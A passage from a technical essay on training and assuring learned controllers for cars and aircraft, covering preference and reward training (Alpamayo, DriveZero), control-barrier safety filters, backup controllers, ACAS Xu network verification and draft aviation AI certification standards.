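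z = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)),

where π_ref is usually the clone. The loss is −log σ(βz), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Before training, the policy equals the clone, so z is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred path becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1.

The loss depends only on how the two paths compare, so it would also be 0.22 if the preferred path became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability would go to other paths that nobody had judged, and some could be worse than either. Adding an imitation loss counteracts this, and Yang and colleagues mention a driving method, CSN, that combines the two losses.

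A takeover provides a natural pair of paths, since the safety driver evidently prefers the new path to the one the policy was following. TakeAD, another method in the survey, builds its pairs from takeovers and disengagements, where the automated system hands back control, and so uses the mistake as well as the correction. But drivers take over only when they notice a problem, so the pairs contain no information about hazards the driver also missed.

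Human preferences can favour behaviour that looks good but is unsafe. DriveDPO, also in the survey, therefore combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores to choose the preferred path. Like every preference method, it learns only from the differences between the paths in each pair. If all the pairs compare smooth driving with jerky driving, training may improve comfort without changing how the car responds to a pedestrian.

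### Rewards on recorded states

Developers of self-driving systems often use "reinforcement learning" for the stage after cloning, but the term covers two different procedures. One is closed-loop training, in which the policy's actions affect the states it encounters next. In the other, the policy generates several paths from a recorded state, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring paths more likely. The next example is another recorded state, regardless of which paths the policy generated.

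Scoring paths on recorded states corrects some faults of the cloning loss. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a score that includes collisions gives the middle path a low value and a path on either side a high one. It can also penalise a ten-centimetre error near a cyclist more heavily than the same error on an empty road. But however good the score is, training on recorded states gives the policy no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

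Yang and colleagues report that a common reward of this kind is NAVSIM's benchmark score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which combines measures of collisions, road-boundary compliance, comfort and progress. Using PDMS for both training and testing weakens the test, because a higher score then shows that the policy has learned what PDMS measures.

### Alpamayo

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, writes a short explanation of its decision before it plans a path. Its first stages use imitation. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the language part learns to predict recorded explanations, and the action part learns from recorded driving by flow matching, a method similar to diffusion. Training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ε,

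z = (1 − t)ε + ta,

and the network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action.

The explanations come from a labelling process designed to avoid causal confusion. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), annotators watch two seconds of video from before a decision and list what could have influenced it. After making the list, they watch the following six seconds and record what the driver did. This order keeps later events out of the list of causes. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

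The developers report that this structure raised a score for causal accuracy by 132.8% over free-form explanations. GPT-5 also did the grading, although it agreed with human graders 92% of the time. More fundamentally, the annotators inferred the driver's reasons from the video. If the driver braked because of a siren, an explanation that cited the car ahead would be wrong even if it seemed plausible.

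The training plan in *Alpamayo-R1* ends with reinforcement learning. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes the later Alpamayo 1.5 as having the same architecture, with reinforcement learning added to make the stated reasoning agree with the action. Agreement makes the explanations more useful to a person checking the system, but it doesn't measure safety, because a car that states that the road is clear and then drives into a hidden obstacle has still acted in agreement with its reasoning.

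*VLADriveBench* also describes a test of whether the explanation affects the driving. The testers replace the model's explanation with their own text, leave the camera images unchanged, and check whether the planned path changes. As a control, they insert the model's original explanation in the same way, and this reproduces the original path exactly. Ordinary recordings don't include this kind of intervention.

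Another group, Gao and colleagues, ran closed-loop tests of Alpamayo 1.5 at junctions and found that its pass rate varied widely between simulators. The tests don't show how much the reinforcement learning stage contributed, because they did not include the same model without it.

### DriveZero

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* uses reinforcement learning first and cloning second, the reverse of the usual order. A teacher policy with 5.7 million parameters starts from random values and trains with PPO in closed loop. The simulator takes its scenes and destinations from real nuPlan recordings, but the teacher never copies the human driver's actions. Most other vehicles follow simple rules that respond to traffic, while pedestrians move as they did in the recordings.

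Collisions and other serious events bring a penalty and end the run. Otherwise, the teacher receives the product of six scores for safety, rule compliance and comfort at each step, plus a bonus for reaching its goal. Multiplying the scores makes it harder for high scores to make up for a low one. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0, the product is 0, but the average would be 0.83.

A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to predict the teacher's path over the next 20 steps. It outputs several paths, and training adjusts only the one closest to the teacher's, so the network doesn't have to average different manoeuvres. The developers can also give the teacher a different destination in the same scene and record another path, which isn't possible with a log of human driving.

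On nuPlan, the teacher averaged 93.0, higher than a replay of the human drives. Searching over a few alternative actions before each decision raised this to 93.6. The camera-based network scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, equal to the human drivers, and 95.3 after training on additional simulated data. On HUGSIM, which it had not trained on, it scored 46.6.

These are the developers' own results, and the tests measure different things. The teacher's nuPlan score comes from closed-loop driving, but the teacher received exact positions instead of camera images. NAVSIM doesn't test recovery from errors, and the network ranks its proposed paths with a component trained on the same kind of score that NAVSIM uses. Its half-point lead over the human drivers on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. The HUGSIM result is the most relevant to a camera-based car, because it comes from closed-loop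 driving with camera images.

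## Safety filters, verification and certification

DriveZero's benchmark scores, like imitation errors and average rewards, summarise how a policy performed in the situations tested, but do not prove that it stays within safe limits elsewhere. An engineer who needs such a proof can put a simpler component around the policy and prove properties of that component, or try to prove properties of the network itself. Aviation bodies are now drafting rules on what evidence they will accept, and one draft covers networks trained by supervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later.

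### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out. It needs a model of the dynamics and a safe set, meaning the states from which the machine can still stay within its limits indefinitely. At every step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses the model to predict the next state.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged.
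4. If not, the filter substitutes the nearest action that keeps the machine in the safe set.

A safety filter checks every action, whereas constrained reinforcement learning limits average cost. The filter works the same way for any policy. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) attributes the popularity of filters to this generality, which lets engineers use an uncertified controller from reinforcement or imitation learning and rely on the filter for safety.

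The safe set is usually smaller than the set of acceptable states. Suppose the lane car must stay within 1 metre of the centre and can correct by at most 15 cm per step. The drift adds a fifth of the offset at each step, so at 75 cm it adds 15 cm, and a full correction only holds the car where it is. Beyond 75 cm the car moves outward whatever the filter does. A car at 80 cm crosses the 1-metre limit nine steps later, even with a full correction at every step.

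A filter that only checked the 1-metre limit would therefore act too late. Under the sluggish rule, u = −0.1x, a car at 80 cm moves to 88 cm and then to 97 cm, and the filter allows both steps because the car is still in its lane. The filter first intervenes when the next proposed action would take the car to 106 cm, but even a full correction then takes it to 101 cm.

When the safe set ends at 75 cm, the filter acts in time. At 70 cm, the sluggish rule's correction of 7 cm would take the car to 77 cm. The filter raises the correction to 9 cm, and the car stops at 75 cm.

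### The control barrier condition

Most filters of this kind describe the safe set by a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the lane, h(x) = 0.75 − |x|. The filter then chooses the correction u that minimises

(u − u_policy)², subject to h(x_next) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) and |u| ≤ 0.15,

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The condition lets the car use up at most a fraction α of its remaining distance to the edge in one step, so a car that starts inside the set never leaves it. In continuous time the same condition reads dh/dt ≥ −αh, with a positive α that need not stay below 1.

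*ShieldNN* (2020) describes how the barrier function turns safety, a property of a whole run, into a check on a single action, with a different set of permitted actions in each state. It also warns that there is no guarantee in advance that a suitable correction exists. With h = 0.75 − |x|, a full correction satisfies the condition at every offset up to 75 cm, but with h = 1 − |x|, no correction satisfies it at 97 cm.

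A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier. With the sluggish rule, it first intervenes at 68 cm if α = 1, at 62.5 cm if α = 0.5 and at 37.5 cm if α = 0.1. But the condition only slows the car's approach to the edge, so for any α the car ends up at or very near 75 cm. There the policy keeps proposing 7.5 cm, the filter keeps doubling it, and the car never returns to the centre. Control theorists know this fault well, and *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites studies in which barrier filters create unwanted resting points, endless cycles and trajectories that grow without limit.

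An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest change it can now, without accounting for the changes it will have to make later. In the lane example, one extra correction of 11 cm when the car is 10 cm off centre would put it on the centre line. If the filter waits until the car reaches the edge, it has to add 7.5 cm at every step from then on. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a function to estimate the total future intervention from each state, and lets the filter correct early even when the proposed action is still permitted. The barrier constraints stay in force. In one simulated collision-avoidance environment, this roughly halved the total intervention over 100 new starting conditions. The environment was the same as in training, so the result doesn't show how well the learned estimate transfers to other environments.

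Someone also has to supply h, which is hard for a machine with many interacting parts. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) describes a way to learn it from recordings of safe behaviour. These recordings contain no failures, so the basic method artificially labels some states as unsafe, including some that are clearly safe. The learned barrier therefore tends to be too cautious. For example, the lane demonstrator starts 50 cm off centre, so a barrier learned from its recordings would give a safe set reaching about 50 cm from the centre instead of 75 cm.

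### When the model or the actuator is wrong

The lane filter's proof depends on numbers that someone has to measure. The largest offset from which the car can recover is

(largest correction − worst outside push) / (drift factor − 1).

With a correction of 15 cm, no push and a drift factor of 1.2, the point of no return is 75 cm. It falls to 50 cm if worn steering corrects by only 10 cm, if the true drift factor is 1.3, or if a crosswind pushes the car outward by 5 cm per step. If all three happen together, it falls to 17 cm. A filter that still uses 75 cm would then apply full steering only after the car had passed the point of no return.

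The filter can also have the same error as the policy. If the engineer builds the filter from the faulty simulator described earlier, in which the car drifts back to the centre by itself, it predicts that every action of the sluggish clone is safe. It therefore never intervenes while the car is in the lane, and the real car leaves the road.

The usual remedy is to shrink the safe set until the added margin covers the worst plausible errors. A limit of 50 cm allows for any one of the three faults above, but it causes more interventions in a car that has none of them.

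Frequent interventions change the states that the policy encounters. The filter holds the sluggish car at an offset of 75 cm, which never occurs in the demonstrator's recordings, and in practice the filter is then controlling the car. A policy that takes its own previous action as an input has a further problem, because that input may now be the filter's action instead.

Training the policy with the filter switched on removes this mismatch. But a reinforcement learner may then depend on the filter, since the unsafe actions it proposes no longer have bad consequences. A small penalty for each intervention discourages this. Engineers can also monitor the penalty after deployment, because a rise in interventions suggests that either the policy or the model no longer fits the machine.

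### Backup controllers

For many machines the safe set is too complicated to write down. A filter can avoid calculating it by using a backup controller, a simple controller that engineers trust to bring the machine to a safe condition. Before each step, the filter simulates taking the policy's action once and then following the backup. If the simulated run stays within the limits and reaches the safe condition, the filter allows the policy's action. Otherwise it uses the backup's action for that step.

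Suppose the lane car's backup steers towards the centre by up to 15 cm per step, and "safe" means within 15 cm of the centre. A filter that simulates five steps ahead accepts actions that leave the car up to 51 cm off centre. The limit rises to 65 cm with ten steps and almost 75 cm with a very long simulation. Longer simulations therefore give the policy more freedom but take more computing time. With a ten-step simulation, the sluggish car no longer rests at the edge. It drifts out, the backup steers it back for a step or two, and its offset ends up swinging between about 55 and 65 cm.

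The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly. It repeatedly predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and flies that recovery when waiting longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground. Like the lane filter, it depends on its model, which here covers the terrain and how fast the aircraft can climb.

Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that outside software can control. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Software on the X-62A can return control to the pilots if the aircraft exceeds preset limits, and two safety pilots on board could also switch the agent off. According to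 DARPA, they did not need to do so during the dogfights.

The flights show that a learned agent can control a fast aircraft within several layers of protection, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform without them. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true rate of flights needing one could still be as high as about one in eight. A human pilot is also an unusually capable backup controller, which most drones and driverless cars will not have.

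### Proving properties of a network

A filter makes a policy's errors less important, but engineers can sometimes prove that the network never makes a particular error. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions, to calculate a score for each advisory in each encounter. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The resulting table was more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about 3 megabytes.

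The network is trained by supervised learning, with the numerical table as its demonstrator, and it copies the table imperfectly. In some encounters, it might give an aircraft a recommendation that the table would not. Testing cannot rule this out, because the inputs (distances, angles and speeds) vary continuously.

A proof can cover a whole range of inputs to an ACAS Xu network. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off or passes z through. For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. But each network has 300 such units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

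The lane demonstrator with its 15 cm limit is small enough to check by hand, because a network with two units represents it exactly:

u = 0.15 − max(0, x + 0.15) + max(0, x − 0.15).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car within 70 cm of the centre stays within 70 cm. Two units give four patterns, one of which is impossible, since the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. That leaves three cases:

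| Offset x | Correction u | Next offset | Largest next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to −0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2x + 0.15 | 69 cm |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | −x | 0.2x | 3 cm |
| 0.15 to 0.7 | −0.15 | 1.2x − 0.15 | 69 cm |

Three short calculations cover infinitely many offsets. The result also holds for any number of steps, because a car that starts one step within 70 cm also starts the next within 70 cm. If the car started at 76 cm, the same calculation would fail and return that offset as a counterexample.

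The proof starts from the final weights, so it would be the same whether they came from cloning, reinforcement learning or hand design. The training method affects only how likely the proof is to succeed.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked the ACAS Xu networks with a solver that splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that none of the 42 networks they tested for this property recommends "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The solver also found a fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and a weak left turn already under way, the network should have continued the turn or announced "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it recommended something else. A check of another property timed out.

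These proofs cover only single recommendations, whereas the lane proof also included the car's motion. Showing that two aircraft never collide would require a model of how both respond to each advisory and limits on the sensor errors. The networks available for study are also simplified, so a proof for one of them doesn't carry over to the operational network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses HCAS and VCAS, open-source approximations of two collision-avoidance systems in the ACAS X family, and reports that their parameter ranges cover only part of those in the official standards.

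Controllers that drive from camera images are hard to verify mainly because the property to be proved is hard to state. "An intruder aircraft within 2 kilometres" can be written as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Proofs are therefore most practical for controllers that receive positions and speeds, and the perception system has to be tested separately.

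### Guarantees when the dynamics change

ACAS Xu needed a finished network and a list of properties. Another approach designs the controller so that a bound on its behaviour holds from the start. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, do this for imitation when the real machine differs from the model. They look at the average distance between the machine's actual path and the path the demonstrator would have taken in the model, and split its worst value over time into two parts:

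total gap ≤ gap from imperfect copying + gap from imperfect dynamics.

A separate layer limits each part. The upper layer is a cloned policy that has to match the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with the state. In the lane example, this second requirement would expose the sluggish clone immediately, because its gain is 0.1 instead of 1.0. The engineer needs to know the demonstrator's gain, which is available exactly from a numerical controller but not from a human.

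The lower layer is an adaptive controller, which needs no training. It compensates for differences between the machine's actual motion and the model's predictions. In the crosswind example, an adaptive layer would detect that the car keeps moving 10 cm farther than predicted and steer to correct for it. But if steering were limited to 15 cm, only 5 cm would be left for other corrections, and the largest recoverable offset on the downwind side would fall from 75 to 25 cm.

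Gahlawat and colleagues don't require a simulator or a demonstrator who answers questions during training, so their method avoids two of DAgger's main costs. They make other assumptions instead:

- The engineer knows how the controls affect the machine, and knows limits on how large the unknown forces and random disturbances can be.
- Under the demonstrator, nearby paths in the model converge at a known rate.
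- The model is accurate on the demonstrated paths.
- The policy is smooth, with known limits on how fast its actions can change from one state to the next.

The convergence assumption is reasonable for the lane demonstrator, which removes four-fifths of any offset at each step. It is harder to justify for a walking robot or an aircraft near a stall.

The guarantee also limits only the average distance from the demonstrator's path. With a 5 cm bound, the car could still be more than 50 cm away up to 10% of the time. Someone also has to show that the demonstrator's path itself stays clear of hazards, because the bound covers only the distance from it. Gahlawat and colleagues validated the design in numerical experiments, not on a real aircraft.

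### What the aviation documents cover

An assessor must be able to trace each part of conventional aviation software back to a requirement. A trained network cannot be traced this way because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. A joint committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing a standard to address this problem since 2019. The committee's presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sets out the scope of the seventh draft.

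The first issue covers only "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", which excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning. A second issue will add techniques such as reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so a cloned policy that stays fixed after training fits the first issue's description, although the presentation does not mention cloning by name.

A second restriction matters more for controllers. Aviation uses a hazard assessment to assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft standard applies only up to level C, which covers major but not hazardous or catastrophic failures, so it also excludes any cloned network whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

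The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a report, due by 30 June 2027, on reinforcement learning and the gaps it exposes in the standard.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, known as NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. They apply to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA plans a second proposal to fit the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

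EASA's guidance has developed faster than its rules. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which EASA (2026) says covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be absent during the operation. Consultation ran until 12 August. The document shows what evidence EASA may ask for but doesn't yet give developers a settled route to approval.

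Some of that evidence concerns training, which the ACAS Xu proofs could ignore. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) maintains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The two positions are compatible because a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and an assessor has to rely on tests and on how the network was made for everything else. EASA also expects evidence for abnormal and rare conditions, as well as monitoring after deployment, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

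Rules for road vehicles focus more on what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This requirement is the same whether the controller was trained by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning.

### Is supervised learning the right boundary?

SAE International and EUROCAE say they limited the first issue to supervised offline learning mainly out of caution, to prevent systems from continuing to learn in service and to avoid taking on too many novelties at once. The first is a good reason to exclude online learning, but most of the reinforcement learning policies in the earlier sections had also stopped learning before testing; Swift's network, for example, did not change during its races.

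A better reason to treat the two methods differently is that an assessor can inspect a supervised learning data set for errors and gaps before training, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data in a simulator. For reinforcement learning, the assessor therefore also has to examine the simulator and the reward, where most of the failures described earlier began. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) shows that developers can at least organise such a safety argument. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding.

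But inspecting the data set gives less assurance for a controller than for a network that recognises runway markings, because covariate shift can take a cloned controller into states that even a flawless data set doesn't cover. The category is harder to apply to DAgger, which uses a supervised loss but trains on data that depend on the learner's own behaviour, usually in a simulator.

Developers could also satisfy the wording without removing the risk. DriveZero used supervised learning to train its camera network from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. An aircraft controller built this way would arguably count as supervised, but any behaviour that exploited a loophole in the teacher's reward would reach the final network as a correct label. An assessor who examined only the labelled data would have no reason to question that behaviour, so the review has to cover whatever produced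 the labels as well.
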